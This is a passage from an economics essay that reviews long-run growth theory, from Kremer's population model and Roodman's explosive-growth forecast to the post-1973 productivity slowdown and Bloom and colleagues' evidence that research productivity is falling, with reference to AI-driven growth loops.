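Population growth can still accelerate even if ideas get harder to find. With λ and β back in the equation, population growth is proportional to L^(λ − β(1−α)), which rises with L as long as r, or λ/β, is above 1 − α. If α is two-thirds, r needs to exceed only one-third, whereas the software loop needs r above 1. The threshold is lower here because doubling farming productivity in this model multiplies the number of people by eight, while doubling the efficiency of AI software only doubles the number of AI researchers.

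Kremer tested the prediction on population estimates that start a million years ago. The growth rates below are averages between his figures.

| Period | Population, millions | Average growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000,000 BC to 10,000 BC | 0.125 to 4 | 0.0004% |
| 10,000 BC to AD 1 | 4 to 170 | 0.04% |
| AD 1 to 1500 | 170 to 425 | 0.06% |
| 1500 to 1800 | 425 to 900 | 0.25% |
| 1800 to 1900 | 900 to 1,625 | 0.6% |
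| 1900 to 1960 | 1,625 to about 3,000 | 1.0% |
| 1960 to 1990 | about 3,000 to 5,300 | 1.9% |

The long-run pattern fits, but growth was uneven. Population grew by about 0.1% a year in the last five centuries BC and by less than half that rate over the next thousand years.

Kremer's second test used a natural experiment. When the ice sheets melted around 10,000 BC, rising seas cut off groups of people that had shared much the same technology. If larger populations produce more ideas, the largest regions should have advanced furthest by the time European ships reconnected them around 1500. The Old World of Europe, Asia and Africa then had about 4.9 people per square kilometre, with metal tools, writing and cities. The Americas, the next largest region, had about 0.4, with farming and cities but very little practical use of the wheel. Australia had about 0.03 and no farming. Tasmania's inhabitants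 lacked many of the mainland's tools, including bone tools and spear-throwers. On Flinders Island, a small island between Tasmania and the mainland, the population had died out.

The ranking has only five entries, and the regions differed in more than size. Eurasia, for example, had more plants and animals suitable for domestication, which would have raised both its population and its level of technology even if population had no effect on ideas. Estimates of Tasmania's population are also too uncertain to show whether its density was above or below Australia's.

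Kremer's full model allows population growth to fall once people become rich enough, as in the demographic transition, so it does not predict an infinite population. The theory therefore explains both the long acceleration and its end.

### Separate growth modes or one long acceleration

The same record can also look like a few long periods of steady growth with jumps between them. Cold Takes' *A note on historical economic growth* describes this as the main alternative to continuous acceleration. The economist Robin Hanson developed this view in *Long-Term Growth as a Sequence of Exponential Modes* (2000), which fits two million years of estimated world output with three modes. Output doubled about every 224,000 years in the hunting mode, every 909 years in the farming mode, and every 6.3 years in the industrial mode.

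Each mode grew more than a hundred times as fast as the one before it, and world output rose a few hundredfold during each. Another jump of that size would make the economy double in days or weeks. Hanson said that the pattern "weakly suggests" such a change within a century, and his caution seems right because the forecast rests on only two transitions. A doubling time of 6.3 years also means growth of more than 11% a year, about twice the fastest rate the world economy has ever reached. Hanson's fit produces this figure by treating the change from farming to industry as still incomplete.

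David Roodman's *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (2020), written for Open Philanthropy, returned to a single accelerating process but added chance. Earlier curves of this type were deterministic, so they couldn't show whether a plague or a slow century was an ordinary deviation or evidence against the curve. In Roodman's model, the growth rate of world output tends to rise with the level of output, and random shocks continually push it up or down. The effects of these shocks persist because an economy that falls behind grows more slowly afterwards. Each run of the model gives a different future, and together the runs give a probability for each outcome.

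Roodman fitted this model to world output since 10,000 BC. Most of the historical observations fell between the 40th and 60th percentiles of what the model predicted from earlier observations, so the agricultural and industrial revolutions were not highly improbable under the model. When he ran the model forward, output became infinite in nearly every run, with a median date of 2047. The spread of dates across runs reflects only the shocks inside the model, not the possibility that the model is wrong.

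Roodman did not take 2047 literally. He noted that infinite output contradicts physics and that growth in the leading economies has been steady for a long time. When he added natural resources that production can use up, the explosion turned into a collapse. He concluded that the human economy is unstable rather than bound to take off.

### How good are the ancient data?

Historians estimate ancient populations from archaeological remains, tax records from a few empires and guesses about how many people a given way of life could support. Estimates of ancient GDP are less reliable, because researchers mostly multiply those populations by an assumed income close to subsistence. A curve fitted to ancient output is therefore largely fitted to the same population guesses again. Even for the last two thousand years, Our World in Data's *Global GDP over the long run* joins three sources, and the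 first join comes in 1820, just as growth was taking off.

*Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* (Ben Garfinkel, 2020) is mainly about how reliable these numbers are. Roodman had mainly compared accelerating growth with growth at one constant rate throughout history, which is a weak alternative. Garfinkel instead compares accelerating growth with a step change, in which growth was slow for millennia and then moved to a much higher rate in the centuries around the Industrial Revolution.

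Kremer's figures give his doubts some support. Average population growth rose from 0.04% a year before AD 1 to 0.06% in the next fifteen centuries, an increase of less than two-thirds. Von Foerster's equation, extrapolated backwards, gives a fivefold increase between the same two periods. Most of the visible acceleration comes after 1500, where a step change and a smooth curve are hard to tell apart. However, AI Impacts' *Was the industrial revolution a drastic departure from historic trends?* plots the size of the world economy against its doubling time and finds the Industrial Revolution almost exactly on the earlier trend, though it calls its analysis "very crude".

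If growth has followed a smooth curve, acceleration is normal for the human economy and the last half-century of steadier growth is the exception. If there was a step, growth has sped up abruptly once or twice for reasons that economists still dispute, and the record doesn't show when it will do so again.

### The Industrial Revolution as a precedent

Many people who expect AI to cause explosive growth use a simpler version of the historical argument. They argue that an economist in 1700 would naturally have doubted that growth would soon be more than ten times faster, and would have been wrong. So people who doubt that growth could reach 20% a year, ten times today's rate, may be wrong too.

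Clancy (2026), in *Is the Industrial Revolution a good precedent for explosive economic growth today?*, thinks the precedent is overstated, though the basic numbers support it. Income per person in the United Kingdom grew by about 0.07% a year from 1252 to 1652 and by about 1.02% a year from 1850 to 1913, roughly fifteen times as fast. This increase shortened the time income would take to double from about a thousand years to about seventy.

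But an average of 0.07% was tiny compared with the ordinary ups and downs of a farming economy, where a good harvest could easily raise income by ten times that in a single year. People in 1700 had often lived through years of growth at or well above the later industrial rate, while hardly anyone in a rich country today has lived through a year of 20% growth. Clancy therefore measures the acceleration against the usual year-to-year variation instead of the old average. He expresses the rise from 0.07% to 1.02% as a number of standard deviations of annual growth, then applies the same number of standard deviations to a modern economy, which gives growth of about 2.8% a year.

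Growth of 2.8% a year is far below 20%, but it would still matter. Over a century, income rises nearly sixteenfold at 2.8% a year, compared with about sevenfold at 2%.

Other data also make the fifteenfold figure look fragile. In *British Economic Growth and Development*, Broadberry (2022) estimates growth per person at 0.13% a year from 1086 to 1700 and 0.48% from 1700 to 1870, which is less than a fourfold rise. Halperin uses 0.01% for the time before the Industrial Revolution and 2% for the modern period, a two-hundredfold rise. When the starting rate is so close to zero, small changes in the data or the dates can change the multiple greatly. The increase in percentage points varies much less, from about a third of a point to two points.

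Clancy's method also has a weakness. Year-to-year variation is a good guide to how surprising one year of growth would be, but not to how surprising a lasting change would be. Good and bad harvests largely cancel out over fifty years, so average growth of 1% over half a century would have astonished an observer in 1700, even though a single year of it would not. Nor is there an obvious reason why the size of a future technological change should depend on how much recessions and booms move GDP today. The 2.8% figure is a fair answer to people who argue from the multiple alone, but it is neither a forecast nor a ceiling.

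The timing gives less support to those who expect a sudden change. In *The Industrial Revolution*, Clark finds that growth in England's economic efficiency rose from near zero to near 1% a year within about fifty years of 1800. He calls this the blink of an eye by the standards of human history, but it is slow by the standards of AI forecasts. The economic historian Nicholas Crafts, whose work is discussed in an IMF article (2025), found that steam power raised British productivity appreciably only after 1830, some sixty years after James Watt patented his improved engine.

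### What the record still supports

Halperin describes a choice between two starting points: the last 150 years of steady 2% growth in the United States, or the much longer period in which the world economy's doubling time fell from about 100,000 years to a few decades. The problems with the ancient data weaken the case for any particular curve, and they make Roodman's date of 2047 and Hanson's projected doubling in days a poor basis for planning. But they don't justify treating 2% as a natural constant, because growth was far slower than that for nearly all of history, whichever estimates one uses.

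Defenders of the precedent can also argue from the mechanism behind past growth instead of the growth curve. In Kremer's model, growth sped up as long as extra output led to more people, and it stopped speeding up when families in richer countries began to have fewer children. AI could restore the link between output and the number of researchers, because a firm or a government can spend extra output on chips and run more AI researchers on them. Davidson's 2021 report for Open Philanthropy relies on this argument. The new link might even be stronger than the old one, because a data centre takes a year or two to build, while a human researcher takes over twenty years to raise and train.

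## 1973 to 2019: productivity slows and the stagnation thesis is stated

American incomes have grown steadily since 1870, but the technology behind them has advanced much less evenly. MIT Technology Review's *Tech Slowdown Threatens the American Dream* (2016) gives Gordon's estimates of growth in total factor productivity (TFP):

| Period | TFP growth per year | Years to double at that rate |
|---|---|---|
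| 1920–1970 | 1.89% | 37 |
| 1970–1994 | 0.57% | 122 |
| 1994–2004 | 1.03% | 68 |
| 2004–2014 | 0.40% | 174 |

Growth in output per hour of work also slowed, from 2.82% a year between 1920 and 1970 to 1.62% between 1970 and 2014, according to Gordon (2016), in *Perspectives on The Rise and Fall of American Growth*. Output per hour also rises when workers get more schooling or better equipment, but Gordon finds that these contributed about as much after 1970 as before, so nearly all of the slowdown was in TFP. Output per hour grew faster from 1994 to 2004, by 2.26% a year, compared with an average of 1.38% for 1970 to 1994 and 2004 to 2015 combined.

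Incomes held up at first because people worked more. Modica (2017) explains in *Productivity and progress* that large numbers of women took paid jobs after 1970, which made up for much of the lost productivity growth. This shift could happen only once, and then the baby boomers began to retire. Figures in Gordon (2018), *Declining American economic growth despite ongoing innovation*, show that output per person aged 16 or over grew by 1.75% a year from 1970 to 2006 but by only 0.35% a year from 2006 to 2016.

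Other rich countries slowed as well. Finance & Development (2017) compares growth in output per hour in the United States and in the fifteen countries that made up the European Union before 2004:

| Period | United States | EU15 |
|---|---|---|
| 1950–1973 | 2.6% | 4.9% |
| 1973–1995 | 1.3% | 2.5% |
| 1995–2007 | 2.2% | 1.5% |

Europe's productivity growth was bound to slow somewhat, because much of its postwar growth came from catching up with American methods. But it kept slowing after 1995, while productivity growth in the United States sped up.

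The latest slowdown in American productivity growth began too early for the 2008 financial crisis to have caused it. Fernald (2014), in *Productivity and Potential Output Before, During, and After the Great Recession*, ran statistical tests for sudden changes in the growth rate and found a drop between late 2003 and early 2006, depending on the measure. The slowdown came mainly from industries that make information technology or use a lot of it, rather than from housing or finance, the bubble industries of those years. Fernald concludes that computers and the internet gave the economy a decade of exceptional growth, after which growth returned to normal.

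On that reading, the puzzle is why growth was ever fast. Gordon had already suggested this in *U.S. Economic Growth Since 1870*, 25 years into the slowdown. Growth was also slow in the late nineteenth century, so he suggested that the decades between the First World War and the early 1970s might be the period that needs explaining.

### Cowen's low-hanging fruit

In *The Great Stagnation* (2011), a short, widely read e-book, the George Mason University economist Tyler Cowen argued that the American economy had grown fast by taking easy gains, which he called "low-hanging fruit". Settlers had free land to farm. Schools and universities took in clever children who would previously have had little education. Between about 1880 and 1940, inventors turned earlier scientific breakthroughs into electricity, cars, refrigeration and mass communication. Later inventions, in his view, mostly improved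 on these.

Education is the easiest of these gains to measure. The average American worker had 9.01 years of schooling in 1940, 12.46 in 1980 and 13.54 in 2005, according to figures in the Washington Center for Equitable Growth's *Is Growth Getting Harder?* (2013). The article estimates that extra schooling used to add about 0.3 percentage points a year to growth in output per person, and projects that this will fall to about 0.1. Years of schooling can still rise, but a country can go from educating a few people to educating nearly everyone only once.

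Cowen's main statistical evidence was that the income of the median American family has grown far more slowly since 1973. This is a poor measure of technology, because median income also stagnates when the rich take a growing share of income. The economist William Nordhaus, reviewing Gordon's later book in The New York Review of Books, noted that real income growth for the poorest fifth of Americans fell from 3% a year to almost nothing. He attributed about half of the fall to slower overall growth and half to rising inequality.

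The book argues more convincingly that GDP includes spending that brings little benefit. Statisticians value most government services at cost, so a wasteful programme adds as much to GDP as a useful one with the same budget. Americans also spend a great deal on medical treatment that does little for their health. As government and health care grow, GDP increasingly overstates how fast living standards are rising.

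Cowen thought the stagnation would end. In his book's subtitle he wrote that America will "(eventually) feel better", and he recommended raising the social status of scientists to bring that about. In 2019 he and the entrepreneur Patrick Collison called for a new field of research into how to make progress faster.

### Gordon's one-time inventions

*Is U.S. Economic Growth Over?* (Gordon, 2012) divides modern growth into three industrial revolutions. The first brought steam and railways, the second brought electricity, the internal combustion engine and running water, and the third brought computers. Gordon thinks the second revolution's inventions, made between 1870 and 1900, mattered most by far, and that the economy took until about 1970 to finish exploiting them.

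Many of their benefits could arrive only once. In 1885 the average North Carolina housewife walked 148 miles a year carrying 35 tons of water, and indoor plumbing ended that work. Central heating and air conditioning brought rooms to 22°C all year round, and changing the temperature further would bring no benefit. The country's shift from three-quarters rural to four-fifths urban could not be repeated either. This is a stronger claim than that ideas get harder to find, because it means no amount of research could produce these improvements again.

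To show how little recent inventions matter, Gordon asks audiences to choose between two packages. They can keep running water and the technology of 2002, or have everything invented since 2002 but use an outhouse and carry their own water. Everyone laughs and chooses the first. The test is unfair because it compares the best invention of a century with the output of a single decade. People in 1955 would probably also have given up everything invented since 1945 before giving up their plumbing.

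His arithmetic is more persuasive. If productivity had kept growing at its 1948–72 pace, an hour of American work would have produced $83.20 of output in 2012, in 2005 prices. It actually produced $53.90. At the slower pace of 1972–96, it would have produced $49.60. The internet boom therefore made up only about 13% of the hourly output lost to the earlier slowdown.

The economic historian Joel Mokyr, who shared the 2025 Nobel prize in economics, thinks the fruit metaphor overlooks that people can build ladders. Science gives inventors new tools, and those tools make further science possible. Seventeenth-century experiments with barometers and air pumps showed that the atmosphere has weight, and the first practical steam engines ran on atmospheric pressure. Mokyr expects computers, lasers and gene sequencing to do for today's research what the microscope and telescope did for earlier research.

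Mokyr is surely right that tools matter, but they improved greatly during the slowdown. Sequencing a human genome cost billions of dollars in the 1990s and about a thousand by 2019, yet TFP growth was lower after 2004 than in any other period in Gordon's table. Mokyr can reply that new science takes decades to reach the economy. Research productivity depends on whether better tools have kept pace with the harder problems that remain, and economists have since measured it directly.

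### The headwinds and the forecast

Gordon also describes "headwinds" that would hold incomes down even if innovation continued. In 2012 he listed six and subtracted their effects from a growth rate of 1.8% a year, leaving 0.2% for the bottom 99% of Americans. He admitted choosing 0.2% for "shock value", because it was Britain's growth rate between 1300 and 1700.

His 2016 forecast, for 2015 to 2040, is more careful and starts from the 1.38% growth in output per hour outside the internet decade.

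| What is growing | Deducted at this step | Forecast, 2015–40 | Actual, 1920–2014 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output per hour | 0.18 for stalled education | 1.20% | 2.26% |
| Output per person | 0.40, mainly for retiring baby boomers | 0.80% | 2.11% |
| Median income per person | 0.40 for rising inequality | 0.40% | 1.82% |
| Median income after taxes and benefits | 0.10 for public debt | 0.30% | 1.69% |

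Most of the pessimism comes from the lower rows, which concern how many people work and how income is distributed. ITIF's *Robert Gordon's Cassandra World* (2014) objected that such factors in an earlier version had little to do with economic growth. That goes too far for population ageing, which does reduce output per person. But only the first row bears on technology, and Gordon's forecast there is mild, since growth of 1.2% a year would make an hour of work 35% more productive by 2040.

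Gordon's productivity forecast did well in its first years. When early figures put growth at 0.7% for 2015, he said in Quartz's *The rise and fall of American productivity growth* that this was "even worse than my book forecast". Later official figures for businesses outside farming show growth of 1.3% in 2015 and 0.3%, 1.3% and 1.4% in the next three years, an average of about 1.1%. His earlier forecast was too optimistic. In *Revisiting U. S. Productivity Growth over the Past Century*, from 2010, he predicted that output per hour would grow by 1.7% a year from 2007 to 2027, but it grew by 0.97% a year from 2006 to 2016.

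The forecast for median income did much worse. Real median household income rose by more than 2% a year between 2014 and 2019, as a long recovery brought people back into work. Five years of recovery can't refute a forecast that runs to 2040, but they show how much the lower rows depend on factors other than technology.

Gordon's view of AI may turn out to be the weakest part of his argument. In a 2016 lecture, *The Current Growth Slowdown from the Perspective of the Special Century*, he called AI's effects "evolutionary" and gave legal searches, reading X-rays, voice recognition and translation as examples. He thought companies mostly used big data for marketing, where one firm's gain is another's loss. Ten years later, AI systems could do far more than the tasks he listed.

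### Free digital goods and the missing $3 trillion

Many people in Silicon Valley thought the slowdown was an error in the statistics. Search engines, maps and video calls cost users nothing, so GDP includes little of their value. Statisticians also struggle to account for new products that do an old job better. In Nordhaus's example, lighting a space for 50,000 hours costs about $350 with incandescent bulbs and $35 with an LED, so the price of light has fallen by 90%. The official price index misses this drop because statisticians link the new bulb into the index as if a dollar still bought the same amount of light.

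GDP has always understated progress. This error could explain the slowdown only if it had grown, and Gordon argues that it shrank. GDP left out most of the value of clean water and of the fall in infant mortality from 22% in 1890 to under 1% after 1950. The consumer price index didn't include cars until the mid-1930s. Correcting for these omissions would make growth before 1970 look even faster.

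The measurement error would also have to be very large to explain the slowdown. If productivity had kept growing at the 2.8% a year of the internet boom, American GDP would have been $3 trillion, or 17%, higher by 2015, Fortune (2016) reported. In *Challenges to Mismeasurement Explanations for the US Productivity Slowdown* (2017), the economist Chad Syverson found that existing estimates of the internet's value to its users fell far short of $3 trillion. For mismeasurement to explain even a modest part of the gap, the digital industries would have to have grown several times as fast as the official figures show. Among the dozens of countries where productivity growth slowed, those that used or produced more digital technology did not slow down more.

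David Byrne, John Fernald and Marshall Reinsdorf (2016) found that better measurement made the productivity slowdown after 2004 slightly larger. Statisticians had understated improvements in computer hardware both before and during the slowdown, but the United States made more of that hardware in the earlier boom years, so the correction raised measured growth most in those years.

Erik Brynjolfsson, Avinash Collis and Felix Eggers (2019) produced the best evidence for the mismeasurement explanation. They asked Americans how much they would have to be paid to give up various services, and the median answer for a year without search engines was about $17,500. Across 250 million adults, that comes to more than the missing $3 trillion. However, search engines were already in wide use by 2004, so much of this value dates from the boom rather than the slowdown. People in 1950 would also have demanded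 a large sum to give up electric light, and GDP didn't include that value either. The mismeasurement explanation works only if the uncounted benefits grew faster after 2004 than before, and nobody has shown that they did.

### Computers, dynamos and the J-curve

In 1987 the economist Robert Solow wrote, "You can see the computer age everywhere but in the productivity statistics." Economists call this the productivity paradox. The historian Paul David replied in 1990 that electricity had been just as slow to raise productivity. Factory owners first replaced the steam engine with one large electric motor and changed little else, which saved little. The big gains came in the 1920s, after they had put a small motor on each machine and laid out the factory around the flow of work. Productivity growth sped up in the mid-1990s as computers spread, which seemed to prove David right.

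Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Syverson turned this into a model in *The Productivity J-Curve*, first circulated in 2018. A general-purpose technology, meaning one with uses across the whole economy, delivers its benefits only after firms have retrained staff and redesigned their work. Suppose a firm has 100 workers who produce 100 units a year, and ten of them spend a year reorganising it around new software. Output falls to 90 and measured productivity drops by 10%, although the firm has built something valuable that doesn't appear in its accounts. The next year all 100 workers return to production and make 110 units. Measured productivity rises by 22%, because nobody counts the earlier reorganisation as an input. Plotted over time, measured productivity dips and then climbs, like a J.

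Syverson rejected one measurement explanation and co-authored another, but the two positions are consistent. His earlier tests were mostly about uncounted benefits to consumers, while the J-curve is about uncounted investment by firms.

The three economists corrected American TFP for investment of this kind in computers and software. The corrected level was 11.3% above the official figure at the end of 2004 and 15.9% above it at the end of 2017, which adds about 0.3 percentage points a year to growth between those dates. The correction also raises growth before 2004, so it does little to remove the slowdown.

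Fernald's industry data fit the J-curve for computers quite well. The industries that used IT heavily had their best productivity growth in the early 2000s, after their spending on it had slowed. But that growth didn't last, as Gordon would expect. For AI, the J-curve was still a prediction in 2019. A slow economy is consistent both with a technology that hasn't raised productivity yet and with one that never will, so confirming the prediction required a later rise in productivity.

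### Regulation, culture and institutions

If the best inventions have already been made, governments can do little about the slowdown. Other writers blame causes that people chose and could change. Nordhaus describes the slowdown after 1970 as a "decline from one thousand cuts", including growing regulation, higher energy prices and the lack of great inventions. In *Where Is My Flying Car?*, the engineer J. Storrs Hall points out that American energy use per person stopped rising in the early 1970s, before the oil crisis. He blames regulators and a culture that had turned against abundant energy.

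Air travel shows how hard it is to separate these explanations. Gordon often notes that airliners fly no faster than the Boeing 707 did in 1958, which he attributes to the cost of fuel. Yet Concorde carried passengers at twice the speed of sound from 1976 to 2003. The American government had banned civil supersonic flight over land in 1973, which closed off the largest market for such aircraft. But Concorde burned so much fuel per passenger that it might have failed even without the ban.

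Gordon rejects institutional explanations for the earlier boom. Daron Acemoglu, Jacob Moscona and James Robinson had linked nineteenth-century patenting to the spread of post offices, which they treated as a sign of a capable state. Gordon replied that American institutions, including the patent system, were fairly stable at the time, so they can't explain why electricity and the telephone arrived when they did. His argument is reasonable for the 1870s but weaker for the 1970s, when environmental and safety regulation expanded quickly.

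His better argument is that so many countries slowed down together, since an American law can't explain a slowdown in Japan. Gordon (2015) wrote in *The Sources of Slowing Growth in Productivity Growth and Potential Output* that "Universal slowdown suggests universal causes." But the evidence from after 1995 supports the opposite view, since European firms could buy the same computers as American ones and got much less out of them. Nicholas Bloom, Raffaella Sadun and John Van Reenen (2012) found that American-owned businesses in Britain gained more from IT than other foreign-owned ones, and they traced the difference to how the firms managed their staff. Institutions and management evidently affect how much a country gets from a technology, even if they don't determine when someone invents it.

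The share of American workers employed by firms no more than five years old also fell, from 19.2% in 1982 to 10.7% in 2011, according to figures in Gordon (2016), *Off Its Pinnacle*. Young firms often bring in new methods and force older ones to adapt, so this decline may have slowed the spread of technology. The decline could equally have resulted from there being fewer new ideas to start firms with.

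Regulation fits the first slowdown better than the second. Rules multiplied around 1970, but they weren't lifted when productivity growth picked up in 1995 or reimposed when it slowed again in 2004, and the industries behind the later slowdown were among the more lightly regulated. On the other hand, according to the Cato Institute, the firms that make information technology produced only 2.5% of output but accounted for most American TFP growth after the early 1970s. Regulation could explain this, because writing software requires far fewer permits than building a power station or testing a drug, but so could a shortage of new ideas, because computing was the newest field and had the most left to discover. Telling these explanations apart requires data on how much research each field was doing, as well as productivity figures.

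## Research takes more effort: the evidence from 1995 to 2024

In the early 1990s the leading theory of growth made a prediction that anyone with a count of scientists could check. Paul Romer's model of 1990 assumed that ideas don't get harder to find and that researchers don't get in each other's way. With β at 0 and λ at 1, the idea production function shrinks to

g = a · L

Doubling the number of researchers should then permanently double the growth rate. The number of American scientists and engineers doing research rose more than fivefold after the early 1950s, which should have taken an economy growing at 2% a year to 10%, but growth didn't rise.

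In *R&D-Based Models of Economic Growth*, Jones (1995) argued that this prediction, known as the scale effect, conflicts with the record of industrialised countries in general. He modified Romer's model to let β be greater than zero. Growth then settles at λn/β, and keeping it steady requires ever more researchers. Economists call this semi-endogenous growth theory. Growth is "endogenous" because it comes from research that firms choose to pay for, and only "semi" because its long-run rate depends on population growth, which the model takes as given.

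American research effort grew much faster than the population because a rising share of workers went into research and people stayed in school longer. Neither trend can continue forever. In *One Cold Link*, Karnofsky quotes Jones's later estimate that population growth accounts for only 0.3 percentage points of the 2% annual growth in American incomes, and that temporary changes like these account for the rest.

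In the late 1990s several economists defended Romer's theory by proposing that a growing economy spreads its researchers over more products. If researchers and products both double in number, each product gets as much research as before and improves at the same rate. The number of researchers can therefore rise without raising the growth rate, even if ideas are no harder to find. This theory also predicted TFP growth better than Jones's did outside the years used to fit it. Choosing between the two theories required measuring research on individual products.

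### Research productivity, product by product

In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020) did this for computer chips, crops, medicine and hundreds of companies. The detailed figures below come from their 2017 working paper.

They measure progress by the growth rate of whatever is improving. They usually estimate the number of researchers by dividing research spending by the earnings of highly educated workers. If spending quadruples while those earnings double, the effective number of researchers has doubled. For diseases, they instead count publications or clinical trials and compare them with the years of life saved by falling death rates.

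| What improved | Period | Fall in research productivity per year | Years to halve | β |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole US economy (TFP) | 1930–2015 | 5.3% | 13 | 3.4 |
| Chip density (Moore's law) | 1971–2014 | 6.8% | 10 | 0.2 |
| Corn yields | 1969–2009 | 6.2% to 9.9% | 7 to 11 | 4.5 to 7.2 |
| Soybean yields | 1969–2009 | 4.4% to 7.3% | 9 to 16 | 3.8 to 6.3 |
| Wheat yields | 1969–2009 | 3.3% to 6.1% | 11 to 21 | 3.7 to 6.8 |
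| Cotton yields, narrow count | 1969–2009 | 3.4% | 21 | 2.5 |
| Cotton yields, broad count | 1969–2009 | rose by 1.3% | – | −0.9 |
| New drugs approved | 1970–2015 | 3.5% | 20 | – |
| All cancers, per publication | 1975–2006 | 0.6% | 116 | – |
| All cancers, per trial | 1975–2006 | 5.1% | 14 | – |
| Breast cancer, per publication | 1975–2006 | 6.8% | 10 | – |
| Breast cancer, per trial | 1975–2006 | 10.1% | 7 | – |
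| Heart disease, per publication | 1968–2011 | 3.7% | 19 | – |
| Heart disease, per trial | 1968–2011 | 7.2% | 10 | – |
| Companies' sales | three decades | 11.1% | 6 | 1.1 |
| Companies' market value | three decades | 9.2% | 8 | 0.9 |
| Companies' employment | three decades | 14.5% | 5 | 1.8 |
| Companies' sales per worker | three decades | 4.5% | 15 | 1.1 |

Each crop has two estimates because the economists counted research in two ways. The narrow count covers work on better seeds, and the broad one adds work on protecting crops, such as developing new pesticides.

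If researchers were only spreading out over more products, research productivity within each product would have stayed constant, but it fell in every case except cotton on the broad count. Bloom and colleagues acknowledge that all the additional research might have gone into improving existing products, while a constant number of people kept inventing new ones as successfully as before. They think this unlikely, since growth in the number of researchers would normally mean more people doing both.

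### Moore's law and the whole economy

Moore's law is the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years, or grows by around 35% a year. The industry kept this up from 1971 to 2014, but by 2014 it needed 18 times as many researchers as in 1971. Each researcher therefore contributed an eighteenth as much to the growth rate. Research productivity fell by a little under 7% a year, which means it halved about every ten years.

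With λ = 1, research productivity equals a · A^(−β), so it falls at β times the growth rate of technology. Dividing one rate by the other gives β:

β = 6.8 / 35 ≈ 0.2

The returns to research, r, are 1/β, or about 5. A direct count gives the same result. Chip density doubled about 21 times in those 43 years while research effort doubled a little over four times, so density doubled about five times for each doubling of effort.

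Chips had one of the faster declines in research productivity but by far the mildest fishing out. Doubling chip density required only about a 15% increase in cumulative research. Research productivity falls quickly when β is large or when technology improves quickly, and chips improved very quickly because the industry kept hiring researchers. Better chips were useful almost everywhere, so companies found the extra researchers worth paying for.

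For the whole economy, Bloom and colleagues measure output as TFP growth by decade and input as American investment in "intellectual property products", which is mostly research and development but also includes software, films, music and books. Effort measured this way rose 23-fold between the 1930s and the 2000s, or 4.3% a year, while research productivity fell 41-fold. Most of that fall reflects the rise in effort, and slower TFP growth contributed a factor of less than two. The decline paused once, in the 1990s, when TFP growth recovered faster than research effort grew.

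TFP grew by about 1.5% a year over the period and research productivity fell by 5.3%, which gives a β of 3.4 and an r of about 0.3. In other words, the economy needs roughly ten times as much cumulative research to double its technology. (The quicker method of dividing TFP growth by the growth of research effort gives 0.36. It assumes steady growth, and TFP growth slowed.)

These estimates assume that researchers never duplicate each other's work. If we allow for some duplication by setting λ to 0.75, the aggregate decline becomes 4.1% a year and β drops to about 2.6, but r is still 0.75/2.6, or just under 0.3. Duplication and fishing out are hard to tell apart in data like these, but r depends much less than β on how much of the effect is attributed to each.

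### Weak points in the estimates

The cancer result depends heavily on how research effort is measured. Research productivity halved every 14 years when measured per clinical trial, but it hardly fell when measured per publication, and with λ = 0.75 the per-publication measure rose slightly. The number of trials is a doubtful measure of effort, since its growth may also reflect stricter demands for evidence or more trials of small refinements.

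In the company figures, growth per researcher could fall within a typical firm even if ideas were no harder to find, because firms often join the stock market while they are growing fast and then mature. The main sample also drops any decade in which a firm shrank. Relaxing that rule changes little, since research productivity still falls by 9% to 10% a year, but it doesn't correct for firms maturing. Of the 469 firms with sales figures for three decades, about 12% had rising research productivity.

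In *Estimating Idea Production*, Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024) raise broader doubts about fitting this equation to data. Researchers often can't match an output to the work that produced it, as the equation requires. Bloom and his co-authors, for example, wanted to include the falling price of light but didn't know how to add up the research on generators, fluorescent bulbs and LEDs. TFP is also an unreliable measure of research output. China's TFP grew by either 3.6% a year after 1978 or roughly nothing, depending on which official or revised GDP series one uses. Often, no model using an available measure of research fits the data significantly better than one in which research has no effect.

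That last point should lower confidence in any precise value of β or r, but it weakens the basic finding less. For aggregate research productivity not to have declined, research effort would have to have fallen by about 44% since the 1930s, in line with TFP growth. Measured effort rose 23-fold, and no plausible correction would turn that into a 44% fall.

### The choice of yardstick

A constant growth rate is a demanding standard because it requires ever larger absolute gains. Suppose a fixed team of plant breeders adds two bushels per acre to corn yields every year. Annual growth falls from 2.5% when yields are 80 bushels to 1.25% when they reach 160. Bloom's measure uses percentage growth, so it shows research productivity halving even though the team still adds two bushels a year. Equitable Growth's *Should-Read* asks why a percentage gain should be the benchmark. Bloom and colleagues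 concede much of this when they write that "Is exponential growth getting harder to achieve?" would in some ways be a more accurate title.

In the equation, the absolute gain per researcher is A times the percentage gain, or a · A^(1−β). As A grows, this stays constant if β is exactly 1, rises if β is lower and falls if β is higher. The objection is correct for chips, where β is 0.2. A researcher in 2014 added over a hundred thousand times as many transistors per chip as one in 1971, so it is odd to say that productivity declined. For crops, β is well above 1 on every estimate except cotton on the broad count, so breeders were getting smaller absolute gains for their effort as well as smaller percentage gains. Nor can the choice of measure explain the 41-fold fall in research productivity for TFP between the 1930s and the 2000s. TFP roughly tripled over that period, so the absolute gain per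 researcher still fell about 13-fold.

The value of r also depends on the units. If engineers measured chips by the width of a transistor instead of the number per unit of area, progress would be half as fast in percentage terms, β would be 0.4 and r would be 2.5. Neither figure is wrong, but the right unit for an acceleration loop is the one in which doubling A doubles the number of researchers. A historical series chosen for other reasons may not use that unit.

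A more serious challenge is that Bloom and his co-authors inferred the output of ideas from research and productivity, rather than measuring it directly. *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas* (Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues, 2026) measures ideas by patents, using confidential census records on every American private firm with employees from 1977 to 2021. Patents per dollar of research fell among publicly traded firms, as earlier economists had found, but rose across all firms. When a firm increased its research spending by 10%, its patents rose by about 2.6% in the late 1970s and by 4.8% in the 2010s.

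Patents may have become easier to get and worth less, so Fort and colleagues counted citations and "breakthrough" patents instead, and those rose as well. They also found that firms whose patent holdings grew faster had faster growth in sales per worker, and this link didn't weaken over time. Growth from other sources slowed, especially after 2002. They suggest that firms may be learning less from each other's ideas.

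However, part of the disagreement is again about how to measure progress. Patents per research dollar correspond to the absolute gain per researcher, which can rise while the percentage gain falls, as happened with chips. The link between growth in a firm's patent holdings and growth in its sales has stayed steady, but a firm with more patents still needs more new ones to grow at the same rate. The census evidence therefore fits some fishing out, with β between 0 and 1, but it is hard to reconcile with a β of 3.4 if patents are a fair measure of ideas. If the economy has become worse at turning ideas into output, the aggregate estimate of r is too low for research itself.

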